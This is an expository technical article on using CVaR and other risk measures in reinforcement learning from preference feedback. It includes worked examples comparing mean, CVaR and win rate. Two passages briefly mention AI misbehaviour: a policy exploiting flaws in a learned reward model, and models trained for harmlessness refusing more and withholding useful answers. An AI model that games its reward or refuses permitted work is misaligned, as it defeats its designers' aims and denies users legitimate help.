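# Risk-sensitive objectives such as CVaR in reinforcement learning from preference feedback

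## Trajectories, pairwise preferences and the definition of CVaR

Reinforcement learning adjusts an agent to increase the score that a reward function gives its behaviour. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write that function. For example, people can recognise a good summary but can't easily specify one in code. Reinforcement learning from preference feedback avoids this problem by learning rewards from comparisons. A person, or a model standing in for a person, picks the better of two runs of the agent, and an algorithm finds rewards that fit these choices. Researchers scaled the method up on simulated robots and Atari games, and it later became a standard step in training large language models, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

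A trajectory is one complete run of the agent. For a robot, it is the sequence of states and actions; for a language model, it is a prompt with its full response. A trajectory's return is its total reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. Environments are usually random and policies often are too, so the same policy produces different trajectories on different runs. A policy's return distribution gives the possible returns and their probabilities.

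A preference label records which of two trajectories someone preferred, but training has to choose between policies. Suppose a passenger prefers a smooth drive to a bumpy one, and a bumpy one to a crash. Those preferences are not enough to determine whether a car that always drives bumpily is better than one that drives smoothly 99 times out of 100 and crashes once. The designer also needs a rule that turns a whole return distribution into one number. The usual rule is the mean. A risk-sensitive rule gives bad outcomes more weight, and the most popular one is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst α fraction of outcomes. With α = 0.05, CVaR averages the returns of the worst 5% of runs.

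### From labels to a policy

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) scaled up an older idea and set out the pipeline in its modern form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. The pipeline has three steps.

Preference feedback can be collected by asking people to compare pairs. In one set of experiments, contractors watched two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and marked which was better, called a tie, or said they couldn't compare them. An average answer took three to five seconds. With language models, the annotator compares whole responses to the same prompt. Liu, Shi and Sun's survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example from the PRISM dataset. A user asks whether the chatbot knows who the South African president is. One model replies "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises the user to check a recent source,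 and the user prefers that answer.

The second step is to fit a reward model, a function that gives each trajectory a number. For this the designer needs an assumption about how rewards produce labels, and the standard one is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂) = σ(r(τ₁) − r(τ₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here τ₁ and τ₂ are trajectories, r(τ) is the return of τ, and σ is the logistic function. If the returns are equal, each trajectory has a 50% chance of being preferred. If they differ by 1, the trajectory with the higher return has a 73% chance. This rises to 88% for a difference of 2 and more than 99% for a difference of 5. Zermelo introduced the formula in 1929 for tournaments, and Bradley and Terry formalized it in 1952, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) recount in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*.

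The link function is the increasing function that turns a difference in reward into a probability of preference. The logistic function is one choice; the Thurstone–Mosteller model uses the cumulative normal distribution. Theoretical work often does not specify the link and assumes only a few properties. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, assume a known, strictly increasing link with σ(0) = 1/2 and σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1, so that swapping the two trajectories swaps their probabilities of being preferred. They also require its slope to stay above a positive constant κ over all possible reward differences. Where a link is nearly flat, a large change in reward hardly changes the labels, so they carry little information about the reward.

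In practice, Christiano and colleagues modified this link function by assuming that the rater answers at random 10% of the time, which turns σ(z) into 0.05 + 0.9·σ(z). The predicted probability that a trajectory wins a comparison therefore never exceeds 95%, however good the trajectory is. They reasoned that people keep making mistakes at some constant rate even when the difference is obvious.

Fitting is then ordinary maximum likelihood. Given n labelled pairs, the algorithm looks for the reward function that makes the observed choices most probable:

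r̂ = the r that maximizes Σ log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), summed over the n pairs

If the current model scores the winner 2 points higher than the loser, the pair contributes log 0.88 ≈ −0.13. If it scores the winner 2 points lower, the pair contributes log 0.12 ≈ −2.13, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce that penalty. Christiano and colleagues define r for a robot clip as the sum of the predicted rewards over its steps. For a language model, engineers typically replace a pretrained model's output layer with a single output that scores the whole response.

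The likelihood depends only on differences between returns, so adding 5 to every return changes no probability, and the data do not determine the zero point of the scale. Christiano and colleagues normalized the predicted rewards to mean zero and a constant standard deviation. A more serious limitation is that one score per trajectory forces preferences into a consistent order. Fang and colleagues point out that if raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, as in Rock–Paper–Scissors, no set of scores can reproduce the probabilities.

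The third step is to train the policy, written π, against the fitted reward model:

maximize over π: E[r̂(τ)], with τ drawn from π

For language models, the objective usually has a second term, −β·KL(π‖π_ref), where π_ref is the model before this stage, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) and β > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. Liu and colleagues explain that the penalty is used because the reward model has flaws, and a policy that moves too far from its starting point may exploit those flaws instead of producing better answers.

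The expectation E enters only at this last step, since collecting pairs and fitting r̂ do not involve ranking policies. Christiano and colleagues reason that if a reward function r generates the human's preferences, the agent ought to receive a high total reward under r. This defines a good trajectory but doesn't settle how to weigh a policy's good trajectories against its bad ones. A designer who worries about the bad ones can keep the first two steps and replace E with something else.

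### VaR and CVaR for rewards

Write R for the random return of a policy. Its quantile function q(u) is the smallest value that R fails to exceed with probability at least u:

q(u) = min { z : P(R ≤ z) ≥ u }

Value-at-risk at risk level α, or VaR, is the α-quantile, VaR_α(R) = q(α). This is the form in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025), which, like most work on reward maximization, treats R as a payoff. Banks adopted VaR as a standard measure of risk, and its weakness is well known there: it marks where the bad tail begins and does not depend on how bad the tail is. CVaR repairs this by averaging all the quantiles up to α:

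CVaR_α(R) = (1/α) ∫₀^α q(u) du

If the outcomes are lined up from worst to best, each with a width equal to its probability, CVaR is the average over the line from 0 to α. In *Expected Shortfall* (2001), Acerbi and Tasche use that name for CVaR and call the integral its most fundamental formulation.

Take a policy with ten equally likely returns: −20, 0, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11. They add up to 40, so the mean is 4. At α = 0.1 the tail is the single return −20. At α = 0.2 it is −20 and 0, with average −10. At α = 0.25 the cut falls in the middle of an outcome. The tail then holds all of −20, all of 0 and half of the probability that belongs to 4:

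(0.10·(−20) + 0.10·0 + 0.05·4) / 0.25 = −1.8 / 0.25 = −7.2

| Risk level α | VaR | CVaR | Mean of all returns at or below VaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| 0.2 | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| 0.25 | 4 | −7.2 | −5.33 |
| 0.3 | 4 | −5.33 | −5.33 |
| 0.5 | 6 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | 11 | 4 | 4 |

CVaR increases with α, from the worst case as α approaches 0 to the mean at α = 1. If the worst return drops from −20 to −2000, then at α = 0.2 VaR stays at 0, while CVaR falls from −10 to −1000.

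The last column of the table uses the definition many people would write down first, the average return given that the return is at most the quantile q(α). This agrees with CVaR for a continuous distribution, but it can be wrong when individual outcomes have positive probability, because the event "R is at most q(α)" can then have probability greater than α. At α = 0.25, the event has probability 0.3. The conditional average also jumps from −10 to −5.33 when α increases from 0.2 to 0.201, while CVaR rises only from −10 to about −9.93.

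Choosing between two policies by their conditional averages can even mean picking one that is never better than the other and sometimes worse. If the returns 5 and 6 in the example drop to 4, the new policy has returns −20, 0, 4, 4, 4, 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11. Its 0.25-quantile is still 4, but five of the ten outcomes now lie at or below 4, so lowering two returns has raised the conditional average from −5.33 to −1.6. CVaR is −7.2 for both policies.

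Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, say the correct treatment "splits the atom" of probability at the quantile. In the example, the atom at 4 has probability 0.10, and half of that, 0.05, belongs to the tail.

Return distributions in this field usually have lumps. If a decision problem has finitely many trajectories and a fixed reward for each, its return distribution consists entirely of lumps, as does the distribution of any batch of sampled returns. *RA-PbRL* (Zhao, Aguilar Escamill and colleagues, 2024), which presents an algorithm for risk-aware learning from trajectory preferences, assumes that the distribution function is strictly increasing and therefore invertible. Taken literally, this assumption cannot hold in the finite problems the paper studies. The definition of CVaR does not need it, because the integral uses only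 q(u) as given above, which exists for every distribution.

Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, prove that the average of the lowest αn of n independent draws (with αn rounded down) converges to CVaR with probability one. The natural estimate of the α-quantile itself need not converge, because when a whole interval of values qualifies as the α-quantile, the estimate keeps moving between the ends of that interval. However, the CVaR estimate uses only a small part of the data. With 1,000 sampled trajectories and α = 0.05, it depends on just the 50 with the lowest returns.

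### Two more formulas for the same number

Algorithms rarely use the integral directly. One alternative is the threshold formula, which Rockafellar and Uryasev published in 2000 in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, as a way of hedging investment portfolios. For rewards it reads

CVaR_α(R) = max over b of { b − E[(b − R)⁺] / α }

where (b − R)⁺ is the shortfall of R below the threshold b, or zero if there is none. At α = 0.25 in the example, try b = 4. The shortfalls are 24 for the return −20, 4 for the return 0, and nothing for the rest, so the expected shortfall is 2.8. The formula gives 4 − 2.8/0.25 = 4 − 11.2 = −7.2. Other thresholds do worse: b = 0 gives −8 and b = 5 gives −7.4.

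Raising b by a small amount increases the first term by that amount. It increases the second term, which is subtracted, by that amount times the share of outcomes below b, divided by α. The objective therefore rises while that share is less than α and falls once it is more than α, so the best threshold is the α-quantile. At that threshold, subtracting the second term lowers b to the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes, which is why the maximum is the tail average. Acerbi and Tasche show that the optimal thresholds are exactly the α-quantiles, so the maximization also gives VaR. In the example with α = 0.2, every b between 0 and 4 gives the maximum of −10.

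The reweighting formula approaches the tail from the other side:

CVaR_α(R) = min over w of E[w·R], with 0 ≤ w ≤ 1/α and E[w] = 1

A hypothetical opponent wants to lower the average return by changing the lottery's probabilities, but cannot multiply any of them by more than 1/α. The opponent gives the maximum weight to the worst outcome, then to the next worst, until the total probability reaches one, which happens after exactly α of the original probability. At α = 0.25, the maximum weight is 4. The returns −20 and 0 get this weight, which raises each probability from 0.1 to 0.4. The remaining 0.2 goes to the return 4, which gets weight 2, and all other returns get weight zero. The new average is 0.4·(−20) + 0.4·0 + 0.2·4 = −7.2.

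The two formulas always agree. For any threshold b and any permitted weights w, E[w·R] = b − E[w·(b − R)], because w averages to one. Replacing b − R with its positive part cannot raise the right-hand side, and neither can then replacing w with its cap 1/α, so E[w·R] ≥ b − E[(b − R)⁺]/α. Every reweighted average is therefore at least as high as every threshold value. Both equal the tail average when b is at the quantile and the weights are concentrated on the worst outcomes, so the lowest reweighted average equals the highest threshold value.

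For a fixed b, the threshold formula contains only an ordinary expectation, which standard reinforcement learning methods can handle. The reweighting formula shows the main danger. As Ni and Lai stress, CVaR can weight a tail trajectory up to 1/α times as heavily as the mean does, or 20 times at α = 0.05, so it can amplify a reward model's error on that trajectory by the same factor.

### Properties that matter for learned rewards

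CVaR is monotone, meaning that if one policy's return is at least as high as another's at every quantile, its CVaR is at least as high. Adding a constant c to the return adds c to its CVaR, so CVaR_α(R + c) = CVaR_α(R) + c. Multiplying the return by a positive factor k multiplies its CVaR by k, so CVaR_α(k·R) = k·CVaR_α(R) for k > 0. This scaling rule fails for negative k because the good and bad tails swap.

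The shift property makes CVaR usable with preference data. Bradley–Terry labels determine returns only up to an additive constant, and adding a constant to every return shifts every policy's CVaR by the same amount, so the ranking of policies does not change. Ni and Lai rely on this property in a protocol where a rater compares each trajectory with the same fixed reference trajectory, and the algorithm learns returns relative to that reference. The reference's return is unknown, but it cancels in the difference between two policies' CVaRs.

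Acerbi and Tasche also prove that the CVaR of a sum is at least the sum of the CVaRs. VaR does not have this property. Suppose two bonds each lose 100 with probability 0.03 and nothing otherwise, and never default together. At α = 0.05, each bond alone has a VaR of 0 and so appears riskless, but the pair loses 100 with probability 0.06 and has a VaR of −100. The CVaR is −60 for each bond and −100 for the pair, which is higher than the sum of −120.

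Randomizing between policies is different from adding their returns, and it can lower CVaR below the average of the policies' separate CVaRs. For example, if a fair coin flip chooses between a policy that always returns 0 and one that always returns 10, the mixture has a mean of 5. Its CVaR at α = 0.5 is 0, because the worst half of the mixture comes entirely from the policy that returns 0. More generally, the threshold formula implies that the CVaR of a mixture never exceeds the weighted average of the separate CVaRs, so a coin flip between two policies cannot have a higher CVaR than the better of the two.

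All of this concerns static CVaR, the CVaR of the whole trajectory's return as seen from the start; nested CVaR, which applies the tail average again at every step, is a different objective. With static CVaR the training problem becomes

maximize over π: CVaR_α(R), with R the return of a trajectory drawn from π

### Spectral risk measures

CVaR weights all outcomes in the worst α fraction equally and ignores the rest. Spectral risk measures generalise it by also allowing the weight to fall gradually. A spectral risk measure is a weighted average of the quantiles, ∫₀¹ φ(u)·q(u) du, where the weight function φ is nonnegative, never increases with u and integrates to one, so worse outcomes get at least as much weight as better ones. The mean has φ = 1 throughout, and CVaR has φ = 1/α up to α and zero beyond. Another example is half the mean plus half the CVaR at 0.1, which for the ten returns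 above is 0.5·4 + 0.5·(−20) = −8. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) is one of a few works that train policies on such criteria. Zhao and colleagues write their objective in a similar way, with a cumulative weight G(u) in place of φ(u). They require only that G run from 0 to 1 with a bounded slope, so their objective also allows weightings that favour good outcomes, which are not spectral risk measures. For CVaR the slope bound is 1/α, the same factor as in the reweighting formula.

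### Signs and tails differ between papers

Papers differ in what α means and in whether higher values are better. Rockafellar and Uryasev measure losses, so the bad tail is the upper one. Their α is a confidence level, "like α = 0.95 or 0.99", and the tail has probability 1 − α. Acerbi and Tasche start from profits and use α for the tail probability, but they negate the result so that expected shortfall is normally positive. Ni and Lai, and Zhao and colleagues, measure rewards, so the bad tail is the lower one, and a smaller α means a smaller tail.

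*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies CVaR to costs and uses two conflicting conventions for α. Its first formula averages the costs above the (1 − α)-quantile, which are the worst α fraction. Its spectral version puts the weight 1/(1 − α) on quantiles above α, which are the worst 1 − α fraction. At α = 0.1, the first formula averages the worst 10% of outcomes and the spectral version averages the worst 90%.

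From here on, R is a reward, so higher is better, and CVaR_α(R) is the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes. A result about losses L = −R at confidence level c converts to this convention through α = 1 − c and CVaR_α(R) = −CVaR_c(L). For example, a 95% CVaR of 12 on a loss scale is a CVaR of −12 at α = 0.05 on a reward scale.

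## How expected return, CVaR and win rate rank the same policies differently

Suppose a designer knows the exact return of every trajectory and only has to choose among three policies. Policy A always returns 5. Policy B returns 10 with probability 0.9 and −20 otherwise. Policy C returns 0 with probability 0.9 and 100 otherwise.

The mean and CVaR each give a policy a number of its own. Pairwise comparison suggests another criterion, the win rate: run two policies once each, independently, and see how often the first one produces the better trajectory. If the rater always picks the higher return and flips a coin when the returns are equal, a policy with return R has this win rate against a policy with return R′:

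P(R > R′) + ½·P(R = R′)

| Policy | Mean | CVaR at α = 0.1 | Win rate against A | Win rate against B | Win rate against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 50% | 10% | 90% |
| B | 7 | −20 | 90% | 50% | 81% |
| C | 10 | 0 | 10% | 19% | 50% |

Each policy comes first under one criterion and last under another. C has the highest mean, because a 10% chance of 100 averages 10. A has the highest CVaR, because even the worst tenth of its runs return 5. B has the highest win rates. It beats A whenever it returns 10, and it beats C when B returns 10 and C returns 0, which happens in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of pairs.

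The win rate depends on how often a policy wins, not by how much. If B's bad return fell from −20 to −2000, its mean would drop from 7 to −191 and its CVaR at 0.1 to −2000, but its win rates would stay at 90% and 81%. Against a fixed opponent, the win rate is the policy's average percentile, where a return's percentile is the share of the opponent's returns that lie below it, counting ties as half. A percentile can't fall below zero, however bad the return. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses this link between win rate and expected quantile in its proofs.

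### The CVaR ranking at different risk levels

The ranking under CVaR also changes with α. Once α exceeds 0.1, B's tail contains all of its −20s and some of its 10s, so its CVaR is 10 − 3/α. C's tail contains only zeros until α reaches 0.9, so its CVaR is 0 up to that point and 100 − 90/α above it.

| Risk level α | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | −20 | 0 | A, C, B |
| 0.3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | A, then B and C tied |
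| 0.5 | 5 | 4 | 0 | A, B, C |
| 0.6 | 5 | 5 | 0 | A and B tied, then C |
| 0.8 | 5 | 6.25 | 0 | B, A, C |
| 0.95 | 5 | 6.84 | 5.26 | B, C, A |
| 1 | 5 | 7 | 10 | C, B, A |

Policy A has the highest CVaR for α up to 0.6, policy B from 0.6 to about 0.967, and policy C above that. C has the highest mean by a wide margin, but it no longer ranks first once CVaR excludes about the best 3.3% of outcomes.

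The CVaR order at α = 0.8 matches the order by win rate only because of these particular returns. If B's bad return were −2000, B would have the lowest CVaR at every α and would still win its comparisons.

### Win rates can form cycles

The win rate has a further problem, which is that it may not produce a ranking at all. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example based on an old puzzle about dice. Three policies each have three equally likely returns:

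| Returns | Mean | CVaR at α = 1/3 | Beats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 9 | 5 | 2 | {1, 6, 8} in 5 of 9 pairs |
| 1, 6, 8 | 5 | 1 | {3, 5, 7} in 5 of 9 pairs |
| 3, 5, 7 | 5 | 3 | {2, 4, 9} in 5 of 9 pairs |

The cycle comes from the randomness of the policies, since the rater has a complete order over the nine returns and never makes a mistake. Neither the mean nor CVaR can cycle, because each gives every policy a single number. The three policies tie on the mean, and {3, 5, 7} ranks first on CVaR at 1/3.

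Cycles matter because much of the early work on preference-based reinforcement learning used the win rate to define what a better policy is. In *From Preference-Based to Multiobjective Sequential Decision-Making*, Weng (2017) counts one policy as at least as good as another if it is at least as likely to generate the preferred trajectory. The best policy is then what voting theory calls a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every rival head to head. A cycle can leave no such policy, and "optimal" is then not well defined, as Buffet, Pietquin and Weng (2020) point out in the survey chapter *Reinforcement Learning*. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) explains that a missing Condorcet winner implies a cycle, but that a winner can still exist when the cycle is among the losers.

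One way researchers have dealt with cycles is to assume that preferences satisfy consistency conditions that rule them out. Weng notes that the paper that introduced dueling bandits, where a learner only finds out which of two options won, made this assumption. The assumption is hard to defend for random policies, because the three policies above form a cycle even under a perfectly consistent rater.

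Another approach is to borrow a voting rule. The survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018) defines the two main ones. Copeland's rule counts how many rivals an option beats more than half the time, and Borda's rule adds up the option's win rates against its rivals. In the cycle, both rules give a three-way tie. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that Copeland winners are often not unique.

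Irrelevant changes to the pool can also break such a tie. If an exact copy of {1, 6, 8} is added, the policy {2, 4, 9} beats two of its three rivals and its average win rate rises from 50% to 52%. It then wins under both rules, although its behaviour has not changed. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) treats Borda's sensitivity to near-duplicates as a practical problem for language models, since a batch of sampled responses often contains many paraphrases of one answer.

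The remaining remedy is to randomize. There is always some mixture of the policies that wins at least half of its comparisons against every rival, and methods that treat policy choice as a game over win rates build on this fact. In the example, the mixture picks each policy a third of the time. Adding exact copies of a policy does not affect this solution, as Halpern and colleagues note. But the mixture returns each number from 1 to 9 with equal probability, so its CVaR at 1/3 is 2, lower than the 3 from running {3, 5, 7} alone.

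The choice of rule matters more on some data than on others. *Copeland Dueling Bandits* (2015) compares the rules on preference matrices from tests of search-engine rankers. The Copeland winner overlapped with the randomized solution in 99.94% of the matrices and with the Borda winner in only 51.49%.

None of these rules accounts for tail risk. The first example has no cycle, and B beats both rivals, has the highest average win rate and gets all the weight in the randomized solution. Every rule therefore selects B, which has the worst tail. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of training language models on expected win rates, an objective that cannot distinguish two policies with similar win rates and very different tails.

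Weng suggests that the win rate may be justified when an agent will face a decision only a few times, because the mean does not account for variability. That seems wrong as an argument for caution, since the win rate selects B, which loses 20 in one run out of ten. Weng's other case is better, because the win rate is the right criterion in a real contest, where only winning counts.

### What an average of noisy labels measures

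So far the rater has made no mistakes and the designer has known the returns. Suppose instead that the designer has only Bradley–Terry labels. A tempting shortcut skips the reward model altogether. Run two policies many times, get one label for each pair of trajectories, and rank the policies by the fraction of labels each one wins. With enough pairs, this fraction converges to

E[σ(R − R′)]

where R and R′ are independent returns from the two policies. What it measures depends on the size of the differences. Around zero, the logistic function expands as

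σ(z) = 1/2 + z/4 − z³/48 + …

If all the differences are small, the cubic and later terms hardly matter, which leaves

E[σ(R − R′)] ≈ 1/2 + (E[R] − E[R′])/4

The fraction exceeds one half when the first policy has the higher mean, so the labels rank policies by expected return. The error of this approximation is at most E|R − R′|³/48. If the differences are large, σ is close to 0 or 1 for every pair, so raters almost never pick the worse trajectory and the fraction approaches the noise-free win rate.

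Policies A, B and C show the transition when we multiply all their returns by a factor k, which represents how sharply raters respond to differences in return. At k = 0.01, even a gap of 100 shrinks to 1, and the higher-return trajectory wins only 73% of the time.

| Factor k | B's share of labels against A | C's share against A | B's share against C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.5% | 51.1% | 49.4% | C, B, A |
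| 0.03 | 51.6% | 51.1% | 50.3% | B, C, A |
| 0.1 | 56.8% | 44.0% | 60.3% | B, A, C |
| 1 | 89.4% | 10.6% | 81.0% | B, A, C |

The ranking therefore depends on how noisy the raters are, even for fixed policies and true rewards. It follows mean reward when raters are insensitive to differences in reward, and win rate when they reliably detect even small ones.

Policy A has the highest CVaR at every α below 0.6, but it never comes first, whatever the value of k. B is better than A by 5 in nine pairs out of ten and worse by 25 in the tenth. B's gains already outweigh its losses on a linear scale, and the logistic function favors B further because it flattens out, shrinking the gap of 25 proportionally more than the gaps of 5.

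Averaged labels can rank policies differently from CVaR at any α below 1. Suppose one policy always returns 0 and another returns −0.1 with probability 0.9 and 10 otherwise. At α = 0.9, the first has the higher CVaR (0 versus −0.1), but the second wins about 0.9 × 0.475 + 0.1 × 1 = 53% of the labels. The same construction works for any other α below 1 if the small loss has probability α and is small enough.

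Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, prove that any score for a model based only on preference data must be an average of the form E[h(p)] if it meets two requirements. Here p is the probability of winning a given pair, and h is some increasing function. The first requirement is that when each competitor always gives one fixed output, the score rises with the probability that the model's output wins. The second is that the score of a mixture of two models is the corresponding weighted average of their scores, with the same rule for mixtures of opponents and of prompts. With h(p) = p, the score is the fraction of labels won. With h(p) = log(p/(1 − p)), the inverse of the logistic function, it is the difference in expected return, provided the Bradley–Terry model holds.

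CVaR fails the mixture requirement because a coin flip between two policies can have a lower CVaR than the average of the two policies' CVaRs. Zhang and Ranganath conclude that win rate, in this generalized sense, is the only evaluation that can matter. But the mixture requirement assumes risk neutrality. They defend it by arguing that a score that violates it weights outputs differently from how often the model produces them, but CVaR is designed to do that. The theorem shows that an average cannot capture tail risk, which does not justify ignoring that risk.

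Whether the inverse link is applied before or after averaging over pairs can also change which policy ranks higher. In *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, Zhang and Ying (2024) ask M raters about each pair of trajectories, estimate that pair's preference probability, apply the inverse link to get a reward difference, and only then average over pairs. This recovers the difference in expected return. For B and C at k = 0.1, the average label is 60.3% in B's favour, and applying the inverse link to that average makes B appear better by about 4.2 in the original units. Applying it to each pair before averaging gives the correct answer, that C is better by 3.

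The algorithm needs many labels per pair. With only one (M = 1), every estimated probability is 0 or 1. The algorithm trims these probabilities so that inverting them doesn't give infinite values. Each inverted value is then plus or minus the same constant, and their average gives no more information than the fraction of labels won.

Even with unlimited raters, Zhang and Ying's estimate is a mean. Calculating a tail criterion requires identifying a policy's bad trajectories and measuring how bad they are, but a policy-level average mixes them with the rest. The designer therefore needs a reward for each trajectory or another way to use the labels, such as comparing every trajectory with the same fixed reference.

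### When the criteria agree

The examples so far are cases of conflict, but sometimes one policy is better by every reasonable standard. First-order stochastic dominance captures the clearest case. A policy with return X dominates a policy with return Y in this sense if

P(X ≤ z) ≤ P(Y ≤ z) for every z

In words, for every threshold z, X is no more likely than Y to fall at or below z. An equivalent condition is that X's quantile is at least as high as Y's at every level. The mean, CVaR and every other spectral risk measure are therefore at least as high for X. If the two policies run independently, X's win rate against Y is also at least one half, with or without Bradley–Terry noise.

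Such agreement is rare for policies that involve a trade-off. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) train language models under a dominance constraint. They note that first-order dominance is only a partial order, so it leaves many pairs unranked. It does not rank any two of A, B and C. For example, B's quantiles are lower than A's up to the 0.1 level and higher above it.

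Second-order stochastic dominance ranks more pairs. It compares the area under the two distribution functions up to each threshold b. This area equals the expected shortfall below the threshold, so X dominates Y in the second order if

E[(b − X)⁺] ≤ E[(b − Y)⁺] for every b

According to *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2023), X second-order dominates Y exactly when the integral of X's quantile function from 0 to α is at least as high as Y's for every α. That integral is α times CVaR, so X's CVaR must be at least as high as Y's at every risk level.

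One direction follows from the threshold formula, CVaR_α(R) = max over b of { b − E[(b − R)⁺]/α }. If X has a lower expected shortfall at every threshold b, the expression in braces is higher for X at every b, and so is its maximum. For the other direction, the expected shortfall below b is the maximum of α·(b − CVaR_α(R)) over all α, so a higher CVaR at every level α means a lower shortfall at every threshold.

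With N equally likely returns, *Rank-size analysis of optimal portfolio weights with a reverse-engineering application* (2026) reduces the condition to N checks, at α = 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1. For the three policies in the cycle, the checks are quick:

| Returns | CVaR at 1/3 | CVaR at 2/3 | CVaR at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 9 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 1, 6, 8 | 1 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 3, 5, 7 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

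{3, 5, 7} second-order dominates both of the others. Nitsure and colleagues point out that a dominant option is weakly preferable for every risk-averse agent, meaning one that maximizes the expectation of an increasing, concave function of the return. Yet {3, 5, 7} loses to {1, 6, 8} in 5 pairs out of 9. The win rate is consistent with first-order dominance but not with second-order dominance, so it can favor one option even when the mean and CVaR at every level rank the other at least as high.

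Nitsure and colleagues found a similar conflict with real language models. Using 5,000 samples from an instruction-following dataset, they combined eight automatic metrics into one score for each response. Flan-T5 had the lowest tail averages and ranked close to last under both orders of dominance, but it ranked sixth by mean win rate, a common benchmark statistic.

The criteria also agree when the agent can produce the best trajectory. If a language model could give the highest-reward response to every prompt, no other policy would do better on any prompt, so the model would rank first by expected return, CVaR at every level and win rate. The criteria conflict when something prevents this, such as a random environment or a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

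Munos and colleagues construct a small case in which the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly. Three responses have rewards 0, log 9 ≈ 2.20 and log 2 ≈ 0.69. Without restrictions, always giving the second response is best by any of the three criteria. If the policy must give the first response twice as often as the second, mixing only those two has a mean reward of 0.73, which beats the 0.69 from always giving the third. Win rate and CVaR instead favour the third response, which wins 50.5% of labels against the mixture and has a CVaR at α = 0.1 of 0.69, compared with 0 for the mixture.

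When two models are compared on the same prompts, one can win more often even if their return distributions are identical. Suppose that on three equally common prompts one model gets returns of 1, 2 and 3, and another gets 2, 3 and 1. Their means are equal, and so are their CVaRs at every level, but the second model wins on two of the three prompts.

### The case for and against a tail criterion

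A good average can hide unacceptable outcomes, which is why some researchers look at the tail. Chittepu and colleagues object to limits on expected cost because such limits give no guarantee against rare but severe harms, such as leaked private data. Buffet and colleagues consider the mean a poor guide when a policy will run only a few times, or when an agent in a hazardous domain must avoid certain states altogether. *Quantile Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert and Weng, 2016) adds the service industry, where a company usually wants nearly every customer to be satisfied, not just the average one. It cites Amazon, which optimized the 99.9% quantile of its cloud services' performance.

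A designer who uses CVaR at 0.1 to choose A over C gives up half of C's mean return. CVaR would still rank A higher if C's good outcome were a million instead of 100. In language models, the safe option is often a refusal. Chittepu and colleagues note that stronger training for harmlessness can make a model refuse more, and a refusal that prevents one bad answer can also withhold many useful ones.

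The choice of policy depends largely on whether one person collects the returns of many runs. Over 1,000 independent runs, A earns 5,000 in total, B about 7,000 and C about 10,000. C's total has a standard deviation of roughly 950, so it almost never falls below A's. The CVaR at 0.1 of the total is about 8,300 for C, 6,500 for B and 5,000 for A. Someone who collects all 1,000 returns and can survive the bad ones should choose C, even if they are very averse to risk.

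If each run affects a different person, the total doesn't show who bears the losses. With B, about 100 people out of 1,000 end up at −20, and the gains of the other 900 don't help them. With C, about 900 people get nothing while about 100 get a great deal. A tail criterion for individual runs makes more sense in this case, and also when a single bad run ends the whole series.

A designer can also combine the mean and CVaR in a spectral risk measure, with weight w on CVaR at 0.1 and 1 − w on the mean. Policy A then scores 5 for every w, B scores 7 − 27w and C scores 10·(1 − w). C ranks first when w is below one half, A ranks first when w is above one half, and B never ranks first.

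## What comparisons of trajectories reveal about their rewards

The designer who ranked policies A, B and C knew the exact return of every trajectory. In practice, designers have to infer returns from preference labels, and many reward functions can fit the same labels equally well, no matter how many labels there are.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat ambiguity about the reward as harmless if all the reward functions that would produce the same data lead to the same answer to the designer's question. Here the question is which of two policies has the higher mean, VaR or CVaR. This test assumes unlimited data, so the designer knows the exact probability of each preference for every pair that raters compare.

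### With a known link function

If the link function is logistic, its inverse turns each pair's preference probability into a difference in returns. Suppose τ₁ beats τ₂ in 73% of comparisons and τ₂ beats τ₃ in 88%. The differences are about 1 and 2, so the return of τ₁ is about 3 higher than that of τ₃, even if no rater ever compared those two. This works for any two trajectories connected by a chain of comparisons. If such chains connect all the trajectories, the labels determine every return up to a single additive constant. Fang and colleagues state this condition for Bradley–Terry models in general. Adding the same constant to every return doesn't change the rankings by any of the three criteria.

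The designer may also not know how noisy the raters are. If the preference probability is σ((r(τ₁) − r(τ₂))/s) with an unknown noise scale s, doubling both s and all the returns leaves every probability the same. This is harmless too, because all three criteria simply double. (It does require one noise scale for all raters, and raters often differ.)

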